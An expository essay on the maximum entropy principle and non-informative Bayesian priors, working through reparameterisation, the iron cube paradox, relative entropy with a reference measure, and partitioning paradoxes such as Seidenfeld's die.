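# Can maximum entropy select a non-informative prior when the uniform prior depends on the parameterisation?

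## Parameters, densities and entropy

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. It selects, from all the distributions that agree with what one knows, the one with the greatest entropy, a numerical measure of uncertainty. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) as a foundation for the physics of heat, and later extended it to statistics in general. Bayesian statistics treats learning from data as revising probabilities, so it needs a distribution to start from, called a prior, and often there is little to base one on. Maximum entropy seems to solve this old problem by supplying a prior. For an unknown that varies continuously, however, the result appears to depend on the coordinate used to describe it, and statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether this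 can be fixed.

### One coin

Take a coin that lands heads with some unknown chance θ. The number θ is a parameter: it has a definite value, and that value settles how probable each possible observation is. If the tosses are independent, the probability of r heads in n tosses is

p(r|θ) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] θʳ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The sampling model is the whole family of these distributions, one for each θ between 0 and 1.

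For a fixed θ, the formula gives the probability of each value of r, and these probabilities add up to 1. The same formula is called the likelihood when r is fixed at the observed number of heads and θ varies. If three tosses give two heads, the likelihood is 3θ²(1 − θ), which is 0.375 for a fair coin, 0.444 for θ = 2/3 and 0.243 for θ = 0.9. A coin with θ = 2/3 therefore produces this result more often than a fair coin does. But the likelihood is the probability of the result for a given θ, so it does not by itself determine how probable it is that θ lies near 2/3.

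To get that probability one needs a prior, f(θ), and Bayes' theorem:

f(θ|r) = p(r|θ) f(θ) / ∫ p(r|θ′) f(θ′) dθ′.

The joint probability of θ and r equals both f(θ) times p(r|θ) and p(r) times f(θ|r). Equating the two products and dividing by p(r), which is the integral in the denominator, proves the theorem. Here f(θ|r) is the posterior, the distribution for θ after the tosses. If the prior is f(θ) = 1 for every θ from 0 to 1, two heads in three tosses give the posterior 12θ²(1 − θ). Its mean, 0.6, is the probability of heads on the next toss.

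Someone who has handled ordinary coins for years would start with a prior tightly concentrated around ½ and finish close to ½. Both people have the same data and sampling model. Jaynes (1968) argued in *Prior Probabilities*, using results from decision theory, that in general, once the sampling model, the sample and the losses from the various errors are given, the choice among the decisions worth considering depends only on the prior.

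### Densities and coordinates

The function f(θ) is a density, which is probability per unit of the coordinate θ, much as population density is people per square kilometre. The posterior above is 1.728 at θ = 0.6, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. Multiplying the density by the width of an interval, or integrating over the interval if the density varies, gives the probability that θ lies in it.

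It follows that a density changes when the coordinate does. A bookmaker might describe the coin by its odds, λ = θ/(1 − θ), instead of its chance. This is a reparameterisation: each θ corresponds to exactly one λ, and the sampling model contains the same distributions as before under new labels. Now consider the event that θ lies in a very short interval of width dθ. In the bookmaker's coordinate this is the event that λ lies in the corresponding interval of width dλ. It is one event under two descriptions, so it must have one probability:

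f(λ)|dλ| = f(θ)|dθ|, and therefore f(λ) = f(θ)|dθ/dλ|.

The letter f stands for two different functions here, distinguished by their arguments. The absolute value is needed for parameters that decrease as θ increases, such as the chance of tails. For the odds λ, θ = λ/(1 + λ) and |dθ/dλ| = 1/(1 + λ)². The prior f(θ) = 1 gives probability 0.1 to values of θ between 0.8 and 0.9. In odds, that interval runs from 4 to 9, so the same probability is spread over a length of 5. Integrating 1/(1 + λ)² from 4 to 9 gives 1/5 − 1/10 = 0.1.

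The likelihood gains no such factor, because the probability of the observed tosses is the same whether the parameter is written as θ or λ. Changing from θ to λ therefore multiplies the posterior density by the same factor as the prior density, and Bayes' theorem gives matching conclusions in both coordinates as long as the priors match. Any arbitrariness comes from the choice of prior.

The position of a density's peak, however, depends on the parameterisation. The posterior 12θ²(1 − θ) is highest at θ = 2/3. Rewritten for the odds λ, it becomes 12λ²/(1 + λ)⁵, which is highest at λ = 2/3, corresponding to θ = 0.4. If we took the peak as the "most probable value", we would conclude from the same evidence that the coin favours heads when we use θ and tails when we use λ.

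### From equal cases to entropy

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when nothing known favours one of them. Pierre-Simon Laplace built the whole theory of chance on it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He reduced a problem to cases about which we are "equally undecided" and divided the number of favourable cases by the number of all cases. If one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white, someone who does not know which is which gives probability 1/3 to drawing black from the third urn. Someone who learns that the first urn is white gives it 1/2. The probability differs although the urns are the same, because for Laplace probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

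Laplace also saw that the choice of cases needs care. To find the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, he counted four equally possible sequences, three of them favourable, and answered 3/4. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert had counted three cases, since a head on the first toss makes the second unnecessary. His cases were a head on the first toss, a tail then a head, and two tails, which give 2/3 if treated as equally possible. Laplace replied that the first case has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. His reply is correct, but it relies on knowledge of how coins behave, which the list of cases does not contain.

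Laplace let θ, the unknown chance that a coin lands heads, take any value from zero to one and weighted all the values equally, which is the prior f(θ) = 1. He meant this weighting for someone with no other information. From it he derived his rule of succession, under which an event that has happened m times without fail has probability (m + 1)/(m + 2) of happening again. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and put the odds on tomorrow's sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons.

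Entropy gives this idea a quantity to maximise. For finitely many alternatives with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Less probable outcomes are more surprising. For an outcome of probability p, −ln p measures the surprise, and the entropy H is the expected surprise. For a fair coin, H is ln 2, or about 0.693. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has entropy 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, about half as much, and a two-headed coin has zero entropy. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities; it grows with the number of alternatives when they are equally probable; and when one choice is split into two successive ones, their entropies add, with the second weighted by the probability of reaching it. D'Alembert's cases illustrate the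 third condition. With Laplace's probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their entropy is 1.040, which is ln 2 for the first toss plus half of ln 2 for the second, which takes place only half the time.

We choose the distribution that maximises H because it is, in Jaynes's 1957 phrase, "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Adopting any lower-entropy distribution that fits the same facts means assuming something beyond them. In an example Jaynes gave in 1968, an impurity atom may occupy any of n sites in a crystal. Earlier measurements show a moderate preference for some sites, with an average of 0.3 for cos(kx), where x is the atom's position and k is a constant. The maximum-entropy distribution favours those sites only as much as needed to reproduce that average. Under this distribution, the expected value of sin²(kx) is 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 that equal probabilities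 would give. If the measured average had been 0.95, the expected value would have been 0.09.

Jaynes supported this with a counting argument. About 10²⁹ sequences of 100 coin tosses contain 50 heads, while only about 1.7 × 10¹³ contain 90. For long runs of n tosses, the number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as e^(nH), where H is the entropy of those frequencies. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore gives the frequencies that can arise in the most ways under the constraints. As Jaynes noted, this does not prove that a real experiment will show those frequencies, since the experiment may be subject to constraints that nobody has written down.

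If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1, entropy is greatest when they are all equal, so the maximum entropy rule includes the principle of indifference as a special case. Like that principle, it needs a list of cases. Applied to d'Alembert's three cases, with no information about the coin, it gives d'Alembert's answer of 1/3 each, which has entropy 1.099 against 1.040 for Laplace's probabilities. Kass and Wasserman, in their review of the field, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), do not consider this much of a practical problem when the number of cases is finite, because scientific judgement usually picks out a sensible list. Jaynes went further and thought that maximum entropy might be the final solution for discrete priors. A continuous parameter has no such list, and the choice of coordinate plays that role instead.

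### Non-informative and improper priors

A non-informative prior is meant to express no knowledge of a parameter beyond its range and its role in the sampling model. Someone who uses one for the coin knows that θ lies between 0 and 1 and is the chance of heads on each toss, but claims to know nothing else about it. Kass and Wasserman take it for granted that it is fundamentally difficult to define "noninformative" uniquely, and the variety of candidates supports their view. *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors*, by Yang and Berger, lists four different functions for the coin's θ alone.

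People want a non-informative prior for both principled and practical reasons. Jaynes held that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities, which requires a rule that leads from the information to the prior. Yang and Berger give practical reasons. Getting a prior from an expert takes time and money, and the expert may refuse or do it badly. A model may have dozens of parameters, with only two or three important enough for anyone to have an opinion about them. Even when an expert's prior is available, it is good practice to repeat the analysis with a non-informative one and find the source of any large difference. They add that an analysis often has to look objective, though they concede that true objectivity is almost never attainable. Non-informative priors are widely used, but José Bernardo warns in *Reference Analysis* that flat priors adopted as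 "noninformative" often hide assumptions that can dominate the result.

Many of the candidates are improper, meaning that they are non-negative functions used as priors although their integral is infinite. One example is a flat prior for a quantity μ that could be any real number. The area under any positive constant is infinite, so the prior cannot be scaled into a probability distribution, and it gives no probability that μ lies between 0 and 1. It still gives relative weights, with an interval twice as long getting twice the weight. Duke University's lecture notes *The Jeffreys Prior* state the usual condition for accepting an improper prior: Bayes' theorem must turn it into a proper posterior, with total probability 1, for every possible observation. The flat prior for μ meets this condition when the data are n measurements of μ with normally distributed errors of known variance σ², because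 the posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the average measurement, with variance σ²/n.

A harder case is the prior 1/[θ(1 − θ)] for the coin, which is in Yang and Berger's list. It rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite at both ends. The posterior is proper once the tosses include at least one head and one tail. After any number of heads with no tails, it is improper because the area near θ = 1 is still infinite. The prior therefore fails the condition in the Duke notes. Jaynes, who had derived it from a symmetry argument, still defended it as the right description of someone who does not yet know whether both outcomes are physically possible.

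When normalisation is the only constraint, maximising entropy gives a uniform density. But a density that is uniform in the chance of heads is not uniform in the odds, and nothing said so far favours one parameter over the other. Can entropy, alone or combined with symmetry or the sampling model, determine the parameterisation in which a non-informative prior should be uniform?

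## How maximum entropy gives a uniform prior, and how a change of parameter undoes it

Deriving a uniform prior from maximum entropy takes only a few lines, one of which involves the choice of parameter. The physicists Podobnik and Živko (2005) give the derivation in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, as part of an argument against non-informative priors in general.

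### Equal probabilities for every interval

Suppose we know only that θ lies between θₐ and θᵦ. We divide this range into N small intervals, where the i-th has width dθᵢ and contains θ with probability pᵢ. If the density f hardly varies within each interval, we can take pᵢ = f(θᵢ) dθᵢ. There are now finitely many alternatives, so the Shannon entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ applies, and we look for the probabilities that maximise it subject to the constraint that they sum to 1.

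The standard tool for maximising under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier. We subtract from the entropy some multiple α of the amount by which the probabilities exceed 1:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1).

When the constraint holds, the subtracted term is zero and L equals H. We can therefore let the probabilities vary independently, find where L is stationary, and choose α afterwards so that they add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each pⱼ to zero gives

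∂L/∂pⱼ = −(ln pⱼ + 1 + α) = 0, and therefore pⱼ = e^(−(1 + α)).

The right-hand side does not contain j, so each of the N intervals has the same probability, 1/N. The second derivative, −1/pⱼ, is always negative, so this is a maximum. For example, if two intervals have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, moving 0.01 from the first to the second raises the entropy by about 0.01, and further transfers keep raising it until the two are equal.

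So far the result concerns the probabilities of intervals. To get a density we must divide by the widths:

f(θᵢ) = 1/(N dθᵢ).

If all the intervals are equally wide, this density is 1/(θᵦ − θₐ) everywhere, and the prior is uniform in θ. Podobnik and Živko state the equal widths as a separate choice, dθᵢ = constant. The maximisation does not require it, because the widths appear neither in the entropy nor in the constraint. If the intervals are narrower in one part of the range, the density is higher there. With suitable widths, the same calculation can give any positive density.

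### Equal widths in one coordinate

Widths that are equal in one coordinate can be unequal in another. "Indifference", a chapter of Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), gives an example. A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. We can describe a cube's size by its side s, which lies between 0 and 2, or by its volume v = s³, which lies between 0 and 8. Each side corresponds to exactly one volume, so if size were the unknown parameter in a model, such as one of an imprecise measuring instrument, either number could label the model's distributions.

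If we divide the range of side lengths into four intervals of half a centimetre, maximum entropy gives each interval probability 1/4. In cubic centimetres, the same intervals run from 0 to 0.125, from 0.125 to 1, from 1 to 3.375 and from 3.375 to 8. Their widths are 0.125, 0.875, 2.375 and 4.625, so the average density per cubic centimetre falls from 2 in the first to 0.054 in the last. If we instead divide the range of volumes into eight intervals of one cubic centimetre, maximum entropy gives each interval probability 1/8. The first of these contains exactly the cubes with sides below 1 centimetre, which therefore get probability 1/8 instead of 1/2.

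Finer intervals do not help. With a thousand equal steps in side, the last interval is still about three million times as wide in volume as the first. In general, a small interval of width dθᵢ has width

dλᵢ = |dλ/dθ| dθᵢ

in a new coordinate λ, where the derivative is taken at θᵢ. Unless that derivative is constant, intervals of equal width in θ have unequal widths in λ, however small they are.

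The derivative is constant for a linear change, λ = aθ + b. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, we multiply by 1.8, which stretches every interval by the same factor, and add 32, which shifts the intervals without stretching them. Equal intervals stay equal, so a uniform prior stays uniform. Maximum entropy therefore does not depend on the unit of measurement or on where the scale has its zero. A uniform prior does not stay uniform under nonlinear changes such as squares, cubes, logarithms, reciprocals and odds.

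Kass and Wasserman point out that this is closely related to the difficulty with finite lists that d'Alembert's three cases illustrate. They give an example for maximum entropy from a critique by Teddy Seidenfeld. After a die has landed, we can record the top face and whether the visible spots on its sides add up to less than, exactly or more than the number on top. That makes 14 possible results. Maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/14, and since 14 results cannot be shared equally among six faces, the top face no longer has a uniform distribution. Splitting some cases and not others changes which distribution is uniform on a finite list, as a non-linear change of parameter does on a line. Unlike a line, though, a die is already divided into cases, because it has six faces whatever we choose to record.

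### How entropy changes with the coordinate

The same dependence appears when we drop the intervals and work with densities. If every interval has the same width Δ, replacing pᵢ by f(θᵢ)Δ turns the Shannon entropy into

H ≈ −∫ f(θ) ln f(θ) dθ − ln Δ.

As the intervals shrink, −ln Δ grows without limit, but it is the same for every prior, so we can drop it without changing which prior has the highest entropy. The remaining term, −∫ f ln f dθ, is the differential entropy, which we write as h(θ) to show the coordinate. The dropped term was the same for every prior only because the intervals had equal widths in θ. If we had used equal widths in λ, we would have got h(λ) instead.

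To compare the two, take one prior and write its entropy in the new coordinate:

h(λ) = −∫ f(λ) ln f(λ) dλ.

The rule for transforming densities says that f(λ) dλ equals f(θ) dθ and that f(λ) equals f(θ) divided by |dλ/dθ|. Substituting both gives

h(λ) = −∫ f(θ) [ln f(θ) − ln |dλ/dθ|] dθ = h(θ) + ∫ f(θ) ln |dλ/dθ| dθ.

The last integral is the expected value of ln |dλ/dθ| under the prior. For a linear change of parameter, it equals ln |a| for every prior, so all the entropies change by the same amount and their order stays the same. For a non-linear change, it depends on where the prior puts its probability, so one prior's entropy may increase much more than another's and become the larger of the two.

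Shannon derived this rule in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which also shows that the entropy of a quantity confined to a region of volume V is greatest when its density is constant, and then equals ln V. He described continuous entropy as a measure of randomness "relative to an assumed standard", namely the coordinate system, with equal small volumes given equal weight. Continuous entropy can also be negative, as it is for any uniform distribution over a range shorter than 1. Neither fact worried him, because the quantities he needed, such as channel capacity, are differences between two entropies, and a change of coordinates alters both by the same amount.

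Someone choosing a prior cannot use that defence. Shannon compares the entropy of a signal before and after the receiver sees the noisy version. Averaged over everything the receiver might see, the distribution of signals afterwards is the same as the one before, so the expected value of ln |dλ/dθ| is the same in both entropies and cancels. Two rival priors are different distributions, so this expected value generally differs between them and does not cancel.

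If θ is the chance of heads for the coin in the previous section, the uniform density on the range from 0 to 1 has the greatest entropy, which is ln 1 = 0. Rewritten for the odds λ = θ/(1 − θ), the same prior has entropy 2. But the odds have no upper limit, so a wider uniform prior with more entropy always exists. A prior uniform over odds from 0 to 100 has entropy 4.6, and one that extends to 1,000 has 6.9. In the odds coordinate, maximum entropy with no constraint beyond normalisation therefore selects no probability distribution. At best, it gives an improper flat prior as the limit of ever wider uniform priors.

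### The cube in numbers

The side and the volume of a cube both have a finite range, so maximum entropy gives a definite answer in either coordinate. Applied to the side, it gives the prior f(s) = 1/2 for s between 0 and 2, with entropy ln 2 = 0.69. Applied to the volume, it gives f(v) = 1/8 for v between 0 and 8, with entropy ln 8 = 2.08.

These two entropies are in different coordinates, so comparing them directly means nothing. To compare the priors we need both in the same coordinate. Since dv/ds = 3s², moving from side to volume adds the expected value of ln(3s²). Under the uniform-side prior, the mean of ln s is ln 2 − 1, so the added term is

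ln 3 + 2(ln 2 − 1) = 0.48,

and the entropy in the volume coordinate is 1.18.

For the uniform-volume prior we go the other way. Its density in the side coordinate is f(s) = 3s²/8, under which the mean of ln s is ln 2 − 1/3. The expected value of ln(3s²) is now

ln 3 + 2(ln 2 − 1/3) = 1.82.

Subtracting it from 2.08 leaves 0.26 for the entropy in the side coordinate.

The uniform-side prior has the higher entropy in the side coordinate (0.69 against 0.26), but the uniform-volume prior has the higher entropy in the volume coordinate (2.08 against 1.18). The ranking reverses because changing from side to volume adds the prior's average value of ln(3s²) to its entropy. Since ln(3s²) is −3.5 for a cube with a side of 0.1 and 2.5 for one with a side of 2, the change adds more to the entropy of a prior that favours large cubes. The uniform-volume prior puts 7/8 of its probability on sides above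 1 centimetre, against 1/2 for the uniform-side prior.

Van Fraassen also considers the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 square centimetres. Applying the rule to area gives a third prior and a third answer:

| Prior | Chance that the side is below 1 | Entropy in side | Entropy in area | Entropy in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Uniform in area | 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.98 |
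| Uniform in volume | 1/8 | 0.26 | 1.31 | 2.08 |

In each of the last three columns, the prior that is uniform in that column's coordinate has the highest entropy. Adding columns for the square root of the side or its fourth power would still give us no reason to choose one coordinate over another.

### Transforming a prior and applying the rule again

It is easy to misdescribe what has gone wrong here. Suppose Anna applies maximum entropy to the side and then wants to talk about volume. She transforms her density and gets

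f(v) = 1/(6v^(2/3)).

This density expresses the same beliefs as Anna's uniform prior on the side, although a reader who saw only this formula would think that she strongly expected small cubes, because it is 400 times as high at a volume of 0.001 as at a volume of 8. The probability of a volume below 1 is the integral of the density from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, the same probability she gave to a side below 1. Her probability for any other range of sizes is also the same whether we state the range in centimetres or in cubic centimetres.

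Ben applies maximum entropy to the volume. His density for the side is 3s²/8, and he gives probability 1/8 both to a side below 1 and to a volume below 1. He is consistent, as Anna is, but they disagree about how probable small cubes are, even though they know the same things about the factory and followed the same rule. A single person who applied the rule afresh in each coordinate would contradict herself. Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, makes the same point with face area. A side of at most 1 and a face area of at most 1 are equivalent propositions, yet the principle of indifference gives probability 1/2 when applied to the side and 1/4 when applied to the face area.

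The objection to maximum entropy is that it selects different priors under different parameterisations. A change in a density's shape is not itself an objection, since every density changes shape under reparameterisation, including one based on years of factory records. Nor is a change in the entropy of a given prior, since the probabilities stay the same. *Of dice and men* (2013), a paper on thermodynamics, deals with a similar puzzle, in which "at random" means uniform in one set of coordinates in the first case and uniform in their squares in the second. Its solution is that the two cases start from different priors. This removes the apparent paradox but gives no reason to prefer either prior. The paper accepts this and treats the uniform prior as no less subjective than any other.

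### The question of a distinguished parameterisation

Podobnik and Živko first raise the objection against Thomas Bayes, who suggested a uniform distribution for an unknown chance when there is no prior knowledge. Relabelling a parameter teaches us nothing about it, so if we are completely ignorant of θ, we are equally ignorant of λ. A rule that turns ignorance into a uniform prior must then make both uniform, which is impossible if λ is a non-linear function of θ. They call maximum entropy a "sophisticated version" of the same principle and repeat the argument with the interval widths. If the widths and the density are both uniform in θ, neither is uniform in λ. They then ask "which (and why) is the distinguished parameterization", meaning the one in which both should be uniform. Since we cannot answer this by maximising entropy, they conclude that we cannot find the non-informative prior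 that way either.

As an argument against entropy on its own, this seems to me decisive.

Jaynes had conceded this point in 1968, when he wrote that maximum-entropy results on a continuous parameter space "lack invariance under a change of parameter" and that the choice of prior there needs a further principle. He then looked for that principle. Podobnik and Živko instead gave up non-informative priors altogether, both in 2005 and in *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference* (2008), and replaced them with a factor that is not a probability distribution. Their argument about entropy does not by itself justify giving up these priors, because something other than entropy might still distinguish one parameterisation.

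Many writers on such puzzles say that the problem is badly posed until someone specifies which parameter is uniform. Van Fraassen objects that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was meant to fill the gap left by missing information. If the problem already named the uniform parameter, nobody would need the principle, or maximum entropy with normalisation as the only constraint. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* also starts from the cube factory, and finds it hard to explain in what respect alternatives must be similar to deserve equal probability. Equal steps in side length and equal steps in volume are similar in different respects.

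A satisfactory answer would have to identify the distinguished parameter from what we already know about the problem. For the factory, we know only a largest size and the geometry of a cube. For the coin, we also know how the chance of heads determines the probability of every possible sequence of tosses.

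## The case that entropy only returns the measure it is given

Jaynes accepted that differential entropy changes with the coordinate, but he blamed the formula. Shannon had derived −Σ p ln p from three conditions for a finite number of alternatives, but the continuous version, −∫ p ln p dθ, merely replaces the sum with an integral. In 1968, following a calculation from his 1963 lectures, Jaynes started again from finitely many alternatives and took the limit as their number grows. The resulting formula has the same value in every coordinate. It also contains a new function that someone has to choose, and the case against maximum entropy is that choosing this function amounts to choosing the prior.

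### From points on a line to relative entropy

The reference measure m(θ) describes how densely n points are placed along the range of θ, not necessarily at equal distances. As n grows, the fraction of points between any two values a and b approaches the integral of m from a to b. A short stretch of width dθ then holds about n m(θ) dθ points, so neighbouring points near θᵢ are about 1/(n m(θᵢ)) apart. Jaynes calls m the invariant measure, and other writers call it the base measure.

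Each point stands for the stretch between it and the next one. If the prior has density p, the probability of the i-th point is the density times that width:

pᵢ = p(θᵢ) / (n m(θᵢ)).

We can put this into the Shannon entropy. The probabilities add up to 1, so the n comes out of the logarithm as a separate term:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln [p(θᵢ) / (n m(θᵢ))] = ln n − Σ pᵢ ln [p(θᵢ)/m(θᵢ)].

As n grows, the last sum approaches an integral, and ln n grows without limit. Like −ln Δ in the earlier calculation, ln n is the same for every prior, so we can drop it. What remains is the relative entropy,

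−∫ p(θ) ln [p(θ)/m(θ)] dθ.

With the opposite sign it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to measure how far p departs from m.

Differential entropy is the special case in which the points are equally spaced. On a range of length L, m is then 1/L, and the relative entropy equals the differential entropy minus ln L. So the older formula also had a reference measure, but it is easy to overlook because it is constant. The density of a length in centimetres has the unit "per centimetre", so its logarithm changes if we switch to inches. The new formula avoids this because the ratio p/m is a pure number.

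To see why relative entropy does not depend on the coordinate, change from θ to λ. Both p and m are densities, so both get divided by |dλ/dθ|, and their ratio stays the same. The probability p(θ) dθ of each short interval also stays the same. Therefore

−∫ p(λ) ln [p(λ)/m(λ)] dλ = −∫ p(θ) ln [p(θ)/m(θ)] dθ.

For the iron cubes, suppose the points are equally spaced in the side s, so that m(s) = 1/2. The prior that is uniform in volume has density 3s²/8 in s, and its relative entropy is −0.43. In the volume coordinate, this prior has density 1/8 and the measure becomes 1/(6v^(2/3)), so the relative entropy is again −0.43. The prior that is uniform in the side has relative entropy 0 in both coordinates, so Anna and Ben can no longer reverse the ranking of their two priors by switching from side to volume.

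Anna and Ben can still reverse the ranking by moving the points. If the points are equally spaced in volume, the uniform-volume prior has relative entropy 0 and the uniform-side prior has −0.90. Their disagreement about the coordinate has become a disagreement about m.

### The maximum is the measure itself

Suppose normalisation is the only constraint. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Taking x = m/p gives

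∫ p ln(m/p) dθ ≤ ∫ p (m/p − 1) dθ = ∫ m dθ − ∫ p dθ = 1 − 1 = 0.

The left-hand side is the relative entropy, which never exceeds zero and reaches zero only if p equals m everywhere. Maximum entropy therefore returns the function m that we put in.

The last step requires m to integrate to 1. If m is improper, we can pick a region over which it integrates to some number M and take a prior proportional to m there and zero elsewhere. The relative entropy of this prior is ln M, which grows without limit as we enlarge the region. So no probability distribution has the greatest entropy, and we can only use m itself as an improper prior.

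Jaynes, who derived the result p = m, wrote that apart from a constant factor, m "is also the prior distribution describing 'complete ignorance'" of the parameter. He acknowledged that the remaining ambiguity is "just the ancient one" in Bayesian statistics.

Kass and Wasserman called the remedy "rather circular", because choosing a base measure is "almost as hard as choosing a prior". When normalisation is the only constraint, the two choices are the same, since maximum entropy returns the base measure as the prior. Wallstrom (2007) argues in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes’ Law* that the base measure must therefore represent complete ignorance if the prior is to be objective, and that we cannot call the method objective if we cannot define a meaningful ignorance prior.

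A defender could say that this is an unfair test, since Jaynes designed the method for problems with more information than normalisation. But m remains in the answer there too. If we know the average values of some functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the distribution with the greatest relative entropy is

p(θ) = m(θ) exp[α₁f₁(θ) + α₂f₂(θ) + …] / Z,

where the numbers α make the averages come out right and Z makes the total probability 1. Suppose we learn that the average side of the factory's cubes is 1 centimetre. Anna's uniform-side measure already has that average, so her prior does not change. Ben starts from 3s²/8, whose average is 1.5, and has to multiply it by a factor proportional to e^(−2.54s). The two now nearly agree about the chance of a side below 1 centimetre, with 0.50 for Anna and 0.53 for Ben. For a side below 2 millimetres, Anna has 0.10 and Ben 0.017. The information has brought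 them closer in the middle of the range and left them a factor of six apart at the edge.

So entropy gives a definite rule for modifying m when constraints arrive, and the circularity charge concerns only the initial choice of m. Jaynes seems to have agreed to the end of his life. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2003), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, describes the problem of turning prior information into a unique prior as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory", for which maximum entropy is one important tool.

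### Letting entropy choose the coordinate

Could we avoid choosing m by letting entropy pick the coordinate as well as the prior? Two short proofs show that we cannot.

Take any density f that is positive everywhere between θₐ and θᵦ, and define a new coordinate u as the probability that f gives to values up to θ:

u = F(θ) = ∫ f(t) dt, integrated from θₐ to θ.

This F is the cumulative distribution function of f. It rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each θ corresponds to exactly one u, and u is a legitimate parameter. Its rate of change, du/dθ, is f(θ). The rule for transforming densities then gives

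f(u) = f(θ) / |du/dθ| = f(θ)/f(θ) = 1.

Every positive density is therefore uniform in some coordinate, and maximising entropy in that coordinate selects it. If we can choose the coordinate freely, maximum entropy doesn't rule out any positive density. This is the continuous version of the argument about intervals, where suitable widths could produce any prior.

Someone who starts from Laplace's uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, θ, and then sees two heads and one tail reaches the density 12θ²(1 − θ). This density is uniform in the coordinate u = 4θ³ − 3θ⁴. A person who had seen no tosses but happened to describe the coin by u would get the same density from maximum entropy and call it non-informative.

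Entropy gives no reason to describe a coin by θ rather than by u = 4θ³ − 3θ⁴, although nobody would choose u. Each is a smooth one-to-one function of the other, and the entropy formula treats them alike. We prefer θ because it is the chance of heads, which is a fact about the sampling model.

The second proof addresses the more specific proposal to compare the uniform priors in different coordinates and keep the one with the greatest differential entropy. A uniform prior over a range of length L has entropy ln L. If we multiply the coordinate by a, the range becomes aL and the entropy becomes ln L + ln a, so we can make the entropy as large as we like by choosing a smaller unit. With the side in centimetres and the volume in cubic centimetres, the entropy is 0.69 for side and 2.08 for volume. If we measure the side in millimetres instead, its entropy rises to 3.00 and exceeds that of volume.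 A change of unit adds no information about the cubes, so a comparison that depends on it cannot be the right way to choose a prior.

We might remove the units by rescaling every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, using s/2 for the side and v/8 for the volume. Every uniform prior then has entropy ln 1 = 0 in its own coordinate, so the priors uniform in the side, the area, the volume, 4θ³ − 3θ⁴ or any other coordinate all tie. Relative entropy has the same defect if we maximise it over p and m together, because every pair with p = m scores zero.

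Some writers justify maximum entropy without relying on Shannon's conditions. Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, interprets it in terms of game theory and distinguishes between ways of applying the resulting distributions, which lets him avoid dependence on the representation in many cases. For an unconstrained density, though, the most basic game of this kind still needs an m. A forecaster announces a density p and incurs a loss of −ln p(θ) at the true value of θ. A uniform density minimises the worst possible loss, since any other density is lower than the uniform one somewhere. If the loss is instead calculated from the density of λ, it changes by ln |dλ/dθ|, which the forecaster cannot influence but which varies with the true value. The worst cases are then elsewhere, and the density uniform in λ minimises the worst possible loss. Choosing how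 to calculate the loss therefore amounts to choosing m.

Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, restates Jaynes's idea as being maximally non-committal about the propositions that the evidence leaves undetermined, and generalises it to first-order inductive logic, which assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. A formal language has a given set of basic sentences, as a die has a given set of faces, but a continuous quantity has no such set. The evidence about the factory leaves open whether the side is below 1 centimetre and whether the volume is below 4 cubic centimetres, each half of its largest value. Giving both propositions probability 1/2 seems non-committal, but because a volume below 4 means a side below 1.59, it assigns zero probability to sides between 1 and 1.59 centimetres, which nothing in the evidence supports.

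### Finite lists have a measure too

Kass and Wasserman point out that the Shannon entropy of a finite list implicitly uses a uniform measure, even though its formula contains no m. With weights mᵢ for the cases, relative entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ). If there are n cases and each has weight 1/n, this equals the Shannon entropy minus ln n, so choosing a list of cases and weighting them equally is one way of choosing m.

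Kass and Wasserman illustrate what they call the partitioning paradox with a question from the statistician Glenn Shafer about whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If the cases are life and no life, maximum entropy gives life a probability of 1/2. If the cases are life, planets without life, and no planets, life gets 1/3. If an astronomer divided the lifeless case into 99 kinds of dead system, life would get 1/100. None of these figures reflects any observation of Sirius.

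Seidenfeld's die, with its 14 recorded results, shows how large the effect can be in a case where everyone knows the sensible answer. Each result pairs the top face with whether the visible side spots total less, the same or more. On an ordinary die, where opposite faces add up to seven, a 1 on top permits only one result, because any side face shows at least 2. A 2 or a 4 permits two results, and a 3, 5 or 6 permits three. Equal probabilities for all 14 therefore give the following chances for the top face:

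| Top face | Recorded results | Probability from 14 equal cases | Probability from six equal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.167 |

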